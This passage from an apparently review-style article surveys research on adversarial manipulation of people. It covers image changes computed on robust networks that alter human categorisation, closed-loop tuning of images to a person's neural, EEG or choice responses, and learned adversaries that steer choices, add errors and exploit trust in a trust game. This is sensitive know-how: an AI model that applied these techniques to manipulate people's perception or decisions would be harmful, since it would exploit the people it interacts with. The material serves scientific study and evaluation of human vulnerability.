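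The smallest changes, of 2 steps, produced the 52% agreement mentioned earlier. A shift of two percentage points is hard to measure because it takes about 2,500 independent choices for the shift to equal two standard errors, far more than one person can comfortably make. The researchers also showed people single altered pictures and asked them to name the category directly. People made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

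### Guessing what a machine would say

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out what a machine has mistaken a picture for. Their eight experiments used images that other researchers had built to fool networks, without regard for human vision. In the first, participants saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". Given the network's label and a random one from the same set, people picked the network's label 74% of the time.

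Zhou and Firestone then offered all 48 labels at once. Some participants guessed the machine's answer, while others answered the question "What is this?" In both versions, about nine in ten participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

That figure makes the agreement sound stronger than it was. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half the images. Zhou and Firestone had counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it on at least two of 48 images, and had added half of those who matched it on one. By that method, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing with the network if they were all guessing at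 random.

Dujmović and colleagues also showed that people's agreement with the network depends on which other labels they can choose from. Across ten images, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random. Agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance is 25%, when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had picked its label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence.

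They then chose 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the alternatives were similar-looking, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. So an attack that transfers well between machines does not necessarily transfer to people.

Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. Their experiments show that people can notice some of the resemblances that networks respond to, but an adversary usually needs the person to be mistaken.

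They also doubted that people could decipher the best-known kind of adversarial example, in which an invisible change makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. They suggested that the eye may be unable to resolve such fine changes. Dujmović and colleagues replied that this can't be the main explanation for all the failures, because the same algorithm produced some patterns that people could read and others that they couldn't.

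### Changes computed on robust networks

The largest effects came from changing the stand-in network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed image changes on four networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at different budgets. They showed the resulting images to 119 people online for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards, and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

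Their budget was a maximum Euclidean norm of 30, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two photographs in their collection are typically about 130 apart by this measure. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 colour values, a change with a norm of 30 moves each value by about 20 of 255 steps. If the search concentrates the change in a quarter of the image, it can move each value there by about 39 steps.

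With changes computed on the best robust network, people no longer named the original category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same size computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect. In the targeted version, people chose the adversary's category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. As a further control, the researchers blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change. This didn't raise the share of answers naming the target category above its starting level.

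The effect doesn't seem to depend on brief viewing, since viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original category. Targeted changes also worked on photographs from the internet (55%) and on images that started as noise (70%).

Participants reported only a category, so the results don't show whether they noticed anything wrong with the picture. The experiment counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original photograph's category. If the search has in effect turned a dog into a convincing cat, "cat" is arguably a reasonable answer, and the experiment has measured how small a change to the image is enough to do that.

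| Experiment | Size of change | Viewing time | Options | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 steps | 63 or 71 ms, then noise | Two categories | Same change, flipped | More errors than with the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, third experiment | 2 to 16 steps | Unlimited | Two versions of one picture | Change towards another category | About 55–57% as predicted; chance 50% |
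| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | Abstract patterns | Until the answer | 48 labels | Other images' labels | 10% agreement; chance 2% |
| Gaziv and colleagues, targeted | Norm of 30, about 20 steps if even | 200 ms | Nine categories | Ordinary network; blended photographs | 60% chose the target; chance 11% |

### Why robust networks make better guides

An influential explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if

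the average of y × f(x) is greater than 0,

so that it points to the right animal more often or more strongly than to the wrong one. It is robust if it still does so after an adversary has done its worst within the budget:

the average of [ min over ‖d‖ ≤ e of y × f(x + d) ] is greater than 0.

As an invented example, suppose ear shape has an average of 0.8 and the adversary can lower it by 0.3. The average stays positive at 0.5, so ear shape is a robust feature. If a fine pattern in the fur has an average of 0.9 but the adversary can lower it by 1.5, the average becomes −0.6 and the pattern points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of feature, and a network will use the fur pattern because it helps with ordinary photographs.

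Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such non-robust features exist in real data. They altered each training photograph slightly so that a standard network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

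The new network classified 63.3% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. So the tiny changes must have carried information about what cats and frogs look like. In a harder version, all images in a category received the same wrong label, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". The visible content therefore trained the network to give wrong answers, but its accuracy was still 43.7%.

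Attacks transfer between networks because networks that learn from similar data tend to pick up similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features misleads both. People rely on these features much less, if at all. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them. At every training step, the search for adversarial changes can reverse these features, so relying on them increases the network's training loss. An adversary that attacks the trained network then has to alter features that withstand small changes, and people use many of those too.

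The strength of the training also matters. In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, a network trained with a budget of 3 was a better guide to human vision than one trained with a budget of 1, and it disrupted people's answers more effectively than one trained with a budget of 10.

Robust and non-robust features may be less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. That could explain why image changes generated with ordinary networks have weak but real effects on people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

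Some adversarial examples use no shared features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared each attacked network with four others that had the same design and training but different random starting weights. A change that fools the attacked network but doesn't affect the other networks' outputs exploits a quirk of one set of weights, and they call it an adversarial bug. Very small changes were often bugs, while larger ones mostly manipulated shared features.

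Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built images to fool one network but not its copies, then slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured them. About 86% went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the adversary's label. An adversary has little reason to expect a person to share a bug. Crawford and colleagues also found that adversarial training protects against both bugs and the misuse of non-robust features. This probably helps when a robust network serves as a stand-in, because less of the search is then wasted on bugs.

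### Where robust networks and people disagree

Even so, robust networks classify many images in ways that no person would. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

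where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If images vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 3.

Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the images in one category varied in about 3,060 directions, out of a possible 3,072. For the most robust networks, they varied in about 250. Real photographs of one category varied in only about 10, or about 20 by a different measure. Nearly all the images found this way looked like noise to a person. Some looked like the right animal, but only for the most robust networks and a few categories such as dogs and horses.

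The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Salvatore and colleagues searched all possible images for those that a network classifies as a cat, but for people they used a collection of photographs. People also recognise cats in cartoons and silhouettes, so the human figure must be higher than 20. Nobody has mapped everything that a person would call a cat, but the noise images suggest that the figure is far below 3,060. An adversary that uses such a network as a stand-in for a person can easily produce an image that works only on the network.

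In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust networks on images that people could classify consistently. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks classified differently. One network might classify a picture as a lion with high confidence, while the other classified it as a race car with high confidence. Researchers call such pictures controversial stimuli. Sixty people judged 1,008 of them by choosing between the two categories, with no time limit and ten judgments per picture.

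Each of the four classifiers correctly predicted between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices on pictures built to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other people who saw the same picture matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better when people were unanimous or said they were certain.

The two classifiers always disagree, so a person's answer matches exactly one of them, and the four scores must average about 50% whatever people do. Only differences between the scores are informative, and none of the four stood out. In simulations where people's answers followed one classifier's predictions, with a realistic amount of noise, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

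Testing 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures gives a fairer measure of the general gap between such networks and people. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks in this group didn't tend to agree more closely with people.

This seems to conflict with the success of Gaziv and colleagues. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to the training photographs, and that the pictures they generated lay outside that area. This is probably only part of the answer, because the changes that worked on people in Gaziv and colleagues' study were up to ten times as large as those in the network's training, and some started from noise.

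The type of training may matter too. Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained against changes with a limited Euclidean norm, and found that networks trained under the maximum norm were much worse at steering people. Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained under the maximum norm. The two experiments also searched for different things, and a robust network can identify many changes that people respond to but still be wrong about pictures chosen because robust networks disagree on them.

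Large, visible changes can also make a picture unrecognisable to people while a network still classifies it correctly. Borji (2026) searched for such changes in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. On small photographs, the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy while a second network, used as a substitute for human viewers, fell to 49%. Random noise of the same size reduced the second network's accuracy to about 15%, so the search was not an especially efficient way to ruin a picture. A test with human viewers supported this difference between people and the network, but it had only five participants and was too small to show much more.

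An adversary that wants any error might therefore overlook changes that confuse people, because its stand-in model still classifies the changed images correctly. Adversarial training did not reduce this failure.

### Judging a test with altered images

An evaluator should look first at the control. Random noise of the same size is a poor control because the search tends to place changes along edges and in dark areas, where people may notice them more. A flipped copy of the change is better because it keeps most of the same statistics, but it may still be less disruptive. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people saw more distortion in the unflipped version, and had to run a further check to show that this hadn't caused their answers.

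A change of equal size towards another category is a stronger control because the same kind of search produces both pictures. Gaziv and colleagues used this control, altering each photograph towards eight different categories in turn. General damage to the image might make people stop choosing "dog", but it can't explain why they choose "frog" when the photograph is altered towards frog and "crab" when it is altered towards crab.

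The list of possible answers matters just as much. A person who sees an aeroplane but may only answer "cat" or "dog" cannot report that the attack has failed. Letting people name what they see, or at least offering an option such as "none of these", would show whether anyone takes the aeroplane for a dog. When experimenters need a fixed list, they should include wrong answers that share the picture's colours and shapes, and report average agreement instead of the share of participants who beat chance.

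An altered picture that shifts an undecided viewer's preference may also have little effect on a viewer who is rarely wrong. Suppose the alteration adds a fixed amount to the evidence for the adversary's category, and this evidence affects choice as a difference in value does under the softmax rule. Moving an undecided viewer from 50% to 56% takes an addition of 0.24, since ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. The same addition would raise the error rate of a viewer who is normally wrong 1% of the time to only about 1.3%. Getting that viewer to choose the adversary's category 60% of the time would take an addition of 5.0, about twenty times as large.

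This is why Veerabadran and colleagues could find a reliable preference but few outright errors with similar pictures. Such a small shift would matter mainly when the viewer is nearly undecided, or when an adversary can show pictures to millions of people and needs to influence only a few. Elsayed and colleagues speculate that someone could make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy. None of these experiments tested that, and making a face look less trustworthy may be quite different from making an omelette look more like a cat.

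### What attacks built on machines can establish

Gaziv and colleagues treat their success rates as lower bounds on how vulnerable people are. With a better model of human vision, researchers might find smaller changes that have the same effect, or steer people toward categories that were out of reach with the study's networks.

Elsayed and colleagues give two possible reasons why their images stopped working once people had time to look. People may be more robust because the brain has feedback connections that the networks lack. Or people with plenty of time may be just as vulnerable, but to different changes that a network without feedback can't find.

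A failed attack can badly mislead an evaluator about how well people resist altered images. An evaluator who used only the ordinary network would have concluded that people withstand any change up to a norm of 30. But when a robust network guided the changes, with the same photographs, budget and task, people answered wrongly about 90% of the time. They had seemed resistant largely because the first attack was weak. There is no reason to think that today's robust networks are the last such improvement, especially since they often disagree with people.

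For the same reason, nobody can compare a human score with a machine's robust accuracy. Gaziv and colleagues report that changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a robust network. This doesn't mean that people are twice as robust, because the attack came from a network with the same design and training as the one it was tested on, so it suited the machine much better than it suited the people. Transfer attacks miss errors even between machines, as the hardened network described earlier showed.

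These experiments also provide little evidence about any particular person, because the pictures were built for viewers in general and the answers were averaged. Reznik and colleagues found that their classifiers did much worse on pictures built against them than on pictures built against other classifiers, and they note an earlier suggestion that individual people may have their own weaknesses of the same kind. Pictures computed on machines would usually miss those weaknesses. An adversary would need to measure a person's responses to find them.

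## Tuning images to a person's measured responses

A closed-loop adversary can use the viewer's own responses to correct its stand-in model, or do without one. Instead of a network's output, its search then works with

s(x) = r(x) + noise,

where r(x) is this viewer's average response to picture x and s(x) is one measurement of it. The search has no gradient to follow unless the adversary fits a model, every measurement takes up the viewer's time, and the same picture gets a different score each time.

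Most of the methods come from experiments on monkeys and mice, where researchers can record individual neurons with electrodes or microscopes and show an animal thousands of pictures in one session.

### Two ways to close the loop

The more direct method is an evolutionary search. It needs an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. The experimenter draws a batch of codes at random, shows the pictures, and scores each one by the response. The algorithm centres the next batch on the best-scoring codes, adjusts how widely the new codes spread around that centre, and repeats. The search assumes very little about how the target works. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues established the approach on monkeys in 2019, using a method called *XDream*.

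The alternative is to fit a model to the individual. The experimenter shows a large set of ordinary pictures, records the responses, and finds the weighted sum of a pretrained network's internal features that best predicts them. The model has gradients, so the experimenter can use it to design new pictures, show them to the same individual, add the responses to the data and refit. Many studies stop after one round, but Cowley and colleagues alternated between recording and retraining to build their model of V4, a middle stage of the visual system, according to Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*.

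An evolutionary search has to run live because each batch depends on the one before, and it has to start again whenever the goal changes. Fitting a model usually requires a break between sessions, but the same model can then serve many goals.

### Driving neurons in animals

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran evolutionary searches in real time on two macaques. In each session they picked one recording site and tried to raise its firing rate with two image generators, one that makes abstract textures and one that makes realistic objects. Each picture appeared once, for a tenth of a second. A batch had 25 to 40 pictures, and they dropped sessions with fewer than 15 batches, so each search they kept took at least 375 presentations.

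Firing rose clearly above its starting level in 74% of the texture searches and 55% of the object searches. In V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, all ten texture searches succeeded and all ten object searches failed. Further along, in posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators did about equally well. A search may therefore fail because the generator can't make the pictures that the target would respond to.

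The fitted-model method also dates from 2019, when Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used it in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* to push sites in macaque V4 beyond their natural levels of activity. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reuses the recordings from that study. Three monkeys saw each picture 31 to 51 times so that the noise would average out.

Walker and colleagues ran a similar loop on mice in the same year. Later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used this method to compare two ways of altering the picture that most excites a neuron. Alterations designed with the model largely preserved the neuron's response. Pictures altered at random produced only 55% as much activity as those altered by design, even though the random changes were smaller.

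In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues attempted the harder task of raising activity at chosen sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of three macaques without changing it at neighbouring sites. On the first day, they showed a monkey 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to responses from about ten sites and used it to alter 50 new photographs for each goal. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions about 40 times each.

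The researchers measured the effect in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary pictures, so 4σ covers nearly its whole normal range. The altered photographs moved activity by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction. For single pictures, the intended shift was 2.6 times the typical shift in unintended directions. One site averaged 514 spikes per second for the altered photographs, compared with a range of 54 to 294 for the originals. The researchers found the alterations nearly invisible.

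Their model predicted that no single alteration would work on every photograph, so they computed a new alteration for each one. They also tested sequences of eight views of a scene, each lasting about as long as a natural glance, and the effect was similar. But they had prepared those views in advance, while an adversary using smart glasses would have to compute each alteration almost as soon as the wearer looked somewhere new.

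The model overestimated how precise the control would be. To see how much of this error came from the fitting, the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated neurons taken from the same network. Even with as many training pictures as ImageNet contains, they achieved only a fifth of the precision that the fitted model predicted. More data from one individual may therefore not close the gap.

### Equal predictions, unequal control

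Robust networks transfer better to human viewers, and the same seems to be true for neurons. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary network and a robust network of the same design to a macaque's neural responses to 800 photographs. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

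The researchers then used each network to make series of 11 pictures intended to raise a site's firing in even steps, and showed them to the monkey the next day. The correlation between intended and measured firing averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. These averages cover only the five most reliable sites in each animal, but Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern across ten networks and five macaques.

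*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains how models that predict neural responses equally well can differ so much in how well they control them. When researchers fit a model to a limited number of noisy responses, the model gives some weight to features that hardly vary between natural photographs. This barely affects its predictions for photographs. But a search for pictures with extreme predicted responses relies on those features, and the pictures it finds have little effect on real neurons.

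Models of the human brain have a similar weakness. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to brain scans of four people. Image changes too small to notice sharply altered the predictions of models built on ordinary networks, but affected those built on robust networks much less. McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan anyone viewing the altered images, so it's still an assumption that the brain's own response would stay the same.

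As with Centaur, prediction accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a stand-in. Comparing the candidates also requires using them to generate images and measuring the person's responses.

### Pictures tuned to individual people

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the fitted-model method to people's choices. The researchers generated ambiguous handwritten digits, for example by searching for a picture that one network classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. In an online experiment, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about nearly 20,000 of these pictures.

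Training a network on the whole group's answers improved its predictions by about 20%. Further training on one person's answers added about 5% for that person, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. Most of this gain came from the most ambiguous pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) similarly fitted group and individual models to judgments of facial expressions.

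To test whether models of individuals could also steer people, Wei and colleagues tested 18 participants in the laboratory. Each judged about 500 pictures, and the researchers fitted a model to each person's answers. They then paired the participants and made pictures intended to lead one member of a pair to answer "3", for example, and the other "7". Each person judged about 360 of these in a second round. The researchers adapted the pictures to people's answers only once, between rounds, and did not refit the models afterwards.

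This is a clever test of individual tuning because both people see the same picture. If the models had captured nothing about how the two people differ, the pair would give the reversed answers as often as the intended ones. The share of pictures on which the pair split between the two target digits rose by about 3% compared with the first-round pictures. Among those splits, the share in the intended direction rose by about 12%.

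People always saw the pictures from networks without individual tuning first, so practice or tiredness might explain part of the difference. But practice doesn't obviously explain why two people would move in opposite directions. The result also doesn't show how much individual tuning would help an adversary that only wants one person to answer "3". Pictures built on the group model might work nearly as well for that.

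Models of a group's average response can already be used to raise activity in whole areas of the human brain. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow. It ran the loop offline, generating pictures from fitted models and showing them to people in the scanner later. Pictures designed for the average of four people's predicted responses significantly raised activity in three targeted areas, including one that responds to faces and one that responds to bodies. Tuning pictures to an individual may matter more for finer targets.

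Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is fast enough for a live loop. *The VEP Booster* (2024) evolved pictures over eight rounds for each participant. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to steer more meaningful content. Ten people each memorised a target picture, then viewed new pictures for five seconds each while the system searched for ones that evoked a similar EEG response. Over ten rounds, participants rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target. The researchers excluded four participants with poor recordings from the analysis comparing EEG scores with ratings, but did not document a numerical cut-off.

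In a separate task, the same participants rated how happy or sad each picture made them feel, from 0 to 1, and the system used these ratings instead of EEG. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. Any website could adapt to a person's ratings in real time like this. But many of the pictures came from collections that most people rate similarly, so a fixed sequence chosen from other people's ratings might have raised the average as much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't explicitly account for differences between people.

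### How many answers a loop needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a set of altered pictures makes one person choose the adversary's answer 55% of the time instead of 50%. After 400 two-choice trials, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above chance. If the evaluator requires a measured rate at least that high, the test will miss a real effect of this size about half the time, because random variation will put the measured rate below 55%.

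To detect the effect four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the evaluator needs about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

trials, where p is the true rate. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 gives 28, and squaring gives about 780.

| True rate | Trials needed | Time at 3 seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 4 hours |
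| 55% | 780 | 39 minutes |
| 60% | 190 | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 47 | 2 minutes |

If the evaluator also has to measure the person's baseline, telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 trials with the altered pictures and as many with the control. The formula also treats the answers as independent, which they won't be if the person sees the same picture repeatedly. In practice the evaluator has to spread the trials over many pictures, so the result describes the method of attack more than any single picture.

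A search can proceed on weaker evidence, because it only has to pick the better picture more often than the worse one. But with ten answers for each of two pictures whose true rates are 55% and 50%, it would pick the better one only about 59% of the time. Fitting a model uses the data more efficiently, since every answer helps to estimate the same weights. This is probably why Wei and colleagues could learn something about a person from 500 answers, though it also helped that their model had already been trained on the group's data.

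People also can't supply data as fast as monkeys do. At 200 milliseconds per picture, plus pauses between trials, the 20,000 presentations in the IT experiment would take about 100 minutes. A person who needed only two seconds to respond to each picture would take 11 hours.

EEG is also noisy. The best of the nine networks that Li and colleagues fitted predicted a person's EEG response with an average correlation of 0.34, and they conservatively estimated that the noise limited any prediction to 0.39. Live runs were noisier still because they left no time for the slower methods that remove the effects of eye and muscle movements, so a search could end up favouring pictures that make people blink.

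The visual system also adapts, tending to respond less to something it has just seen. The pictures in an evolutionary search become more alike as the search proceeds, so later ones may score badly even if they would work well on someone who hadn't seen the earlier ones. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues dealt with this by showing original and altered photographs in random order. An adversary could also mix in unrelated pictures, but that would take more of the person's time.

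Responses also drift. Tiredness, a change of mood or a slightly different headset position can make a model fitted one day inaccurate the next. Wang and Ponce mixed the pictures from their two searches within each batch so that a change in the monkey's state would affect both, but still discarded 16 of 170 sessions as unstable or too short. When the loop runs between sessions, the experimenter should show some of the original pictures again on the second day. Otherwise a change in the person may look like an effect of the new pictures.

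### From a neural signal to a decision

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues drove neurons far outside their normal range with image changes that were hard to see, but did not test whether the monkeys perceived anything differently. They suggest that many states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept. Their experiments controlled about ten sites at a time in an area with roughly ten million neurons.

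A simple model shows how a large neural effect can have little influence on a choice. Suppose the decision depends on activity along one direction in the space of possible neural states. If an attack shifts activity by m along a direction at an angle θ to that one, the input to the decision changes by m × cos θ. The researchers cite estimates that activity in IT cortex varies along at least 1,000 independent directions. Two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. At that angle, a shift of 2.7σ would change the input to the decision by less than 0.1σ. An adversary that knew the right direction would do much better, but finding it would require measuring decisions as well as neural activity.

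Driving neurons can change behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to guide electrical stimulation of monkeys' brains and influenced their visual choices. But that method requires an implant, and it doesn't show that pictures could have the same effect. Reznik and colleagues point out that a robust network can share enough features with the brain to control neurons even if it doesn't divide pictures into categories as people do.

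For most adversaries, a person's clicks and ratings are easier to collect than EEG and closer to what the adversary wants to change. EEG could in principle speed up the search, because it provides many numbers per picture instead of the single number a click provides. To test this, researchers would need to run the same attack with and without EEG, for the same number of trials, and compare the target shares.

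## Testing people with adversarial reward and timing schedules

Dezfouli and colleagues tested four adversaries, three closed-loop and one open-loop, on volunteers across three tasks. The volunteers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs. They earned 40 cents for taking part and, in two of the tasks, a bonus that depended on their choices.

### Rewards placed out of sight

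In the reward task, 157 people chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant the choice had earned a cent, and a sad face meant it had earned nothing. With the usual 25 rewards for each square, the adversary got people to pick the target square on 70% of trials on average.

Dezfouli and colleagues compared this figure with an even split of 50% and had no control group playing against randomly placed rewards. They give the left square as an example of a target fixed in advance, but don't say whether the side varied between people. If it was always the left, a general preference for that side could account for a few of the 20 percentage points above 50%.

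To find out how the adversary worked, the researchers ran it against their stand-in model and looked at single sessions. In one, the adversary began by placing a reward on the target in every trial. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, the adversary placed rewards there less often, which saved them for later and hardly changed the choices. It also began to use up the other square's rewards on trials when the simulated person was unlikely to choose that square. When the simulated person chose it anyway, the adversary made the target's rewards more frequent for a few trials.

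In another session, the adversary exploited a habit. The simulated person would try the other square once, find nothing, and usually return to the target on the next trial. After each of these visits, the adversary put a reward on the other square just as the person was leaving it.

The adversary built for Q-learners used different tactics. In the first half, it gave the target option a few rewards and the other option none. Towards the end, it used up the other option's rewards whenever the learner was more likely than not to pick the target, and it added target rewards to offset the damage. This difference helps explain why neither adversary did well against the kind of learner the other was built for.

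These descriptions come from a few simulated sessions, so they don't show which tactic was responsible for the effect on people. An experimenter could find out by disabling one tactic at a time, for instance by preventing the adversary from placing a reward on the other square right after a visit.

### Rare events late in the session

The second task, go/no-go, tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, people saw either a common symbol, such as an orange circle, or a rare one, such as a blue triangle. They had to press the space bar for the common symbol and do nothing for the rare one. The rare symbol appeared on 35 trials (10%), and the adversary could choose only which trials those were.

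The open-loop adversary set the probability that the next symbol would be rare using only the trial number and how many symbols of each kind it had already used. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, while 770 people who saw the symbols in random order made 9.5. Dezfouli and colleagues regard any significant change as an achievement in such a simple task. The extra 2.2 errors are an increase of nearly a quarter, but even if they all fell on rare symbols, they would affect about 6% of those symbols.

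The adversary moved the rare symbols towards the end of the session. People in the random-order group had more often failed to hold back in later trials, so a rare symbol was more likely to lead to an error there. Putting all 35 at the end would probably have backfired, because people would have needed to stay alert only for a short stretch. The adversary therefore spread them out and made them gradually more frequent.

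The search may have found only that people make more errors as they tire. The experiment can't rule this out, because the comparison group saw rare symbols at a constant rate. A better comparison would use random orders in which rare symbols become more frequent at the same pace as in the adversary's orders. If people made 11.7 errors with those as well, someone could have designed the attack without the search, knowing only that people tire.

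The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to the order. The researchers needed the random-order data to train the stand-in, so they collected it first and did not assign people to the two groups at random. Volunteers recruited later may simply have been a little less careful.

The researchers also applied the cut-off of 32 errors to the people who faced the adversary, even though the adversary was meant to increase errors. If the adversary's order pushed someone from 30 errors to 33, the researchers excluded that person, and the results no longer reflected the adversary's success. The cut-off therefore probably makes the attack look weaker than it was. The paper doesn't report how many people the researchers removed from each group, which would help show whether it did. The cut-off also excludes the least careful people, who may be the easiest to attack.

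An adversary that could see response times might do better. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews experiments that use a person's own speed to decide when to present something. In two, a program averaged the last three response times and acted when that average was more than one standard deviation faster or slower than the person's usual pace. People remembered less of what they saw during the fast stretches.

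An adversary could use the same trigger to show a rare symbol just when the pressing has become automatic. The evidence that speed reveals mind-wandering is mixed, as Shelat and colleagues point out, and a larger analysis of 386 people did not consistently find the link. But speeding up did predict errors in that analysis, which is enough for an adversary that aims only to cause errors. Reacting quickly enough is a small technical obstacle. Trials in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment came too quickly for a remote server, so they ran their adversary inside the participant's web browser, where response times are available immediately.

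### Earning trust and spending it

The third task is a game in which a person plays an investor and the adversary plays a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and gives the trustee as many as they like. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee sends back 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

The stand-in was trained on games in which people played against a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. The selfish adversary, whose objective was to earn as much as possible, then played 209 people. The fair one, whose objective was to equalise the two players' totals, played 155.

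The selfish adversary made large repayments at first, cut them sharply later and repaid nothing in the last round. Early on, it repaid an especially high share, up to 75%, to people who invested little. This costs the adversary little, since an investment of 4 units becomes 12 and 75% of that is 9 units. If the investor responds by investing all 20 units in the next round, the adversary receives 60.

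The adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee, but the random trustee was easy to beat. It gave back half the money on average whatever the investor did, and it kept repaying in the last round, when repaying could no longer earn it anything. A more informative comparison would be a trustee that follows a simple exploitative rule, such as repaying half for eight rounds and nothing for the last two. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the adversary could exploit people's trust but not how much its training helped.

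The fair adversary had to raise investments too, for a reason that follows from the rules. If the investor hands over I units and the trustee repays R, the investor ends the round with 20 − I + R and the trustee with 3I − R. The two are equal when

R = 2I − 10.

With an investment of 10, the trustee should repay 10 of its 30 units, and each player ends up with 20. With an investment of 20, it should repay half, and each ends up with 30. Below 5 units no repayment can make the round equal, because the investor stays ahead even if the trustee keeps everything.

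The fair adversary therefore made large early repayments to low investors and later repaid roughly in proportion to what they invested. People invested more as the game went on, and the gap between the players' totals was smaller than with either other trustee. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the stand-in.

### One competition, two winners

The reward task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019. Research teams could submit a fixed schedule to a static track, an adaptive program to a dynamic track, or both, and the organisers judged the tracks separately. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of choice ("choice engineering") shape behaviour better than psychological rules of thumb ("choice architecture"). To help entrants tune their designs, they released data from 400 people, with 20 people playing each of 20 random schedules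 (*Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes the set).

In all, 3,521 people on Mechanical Turk took part, each facing one schedule. The organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well, to measure the best ones most precisely.

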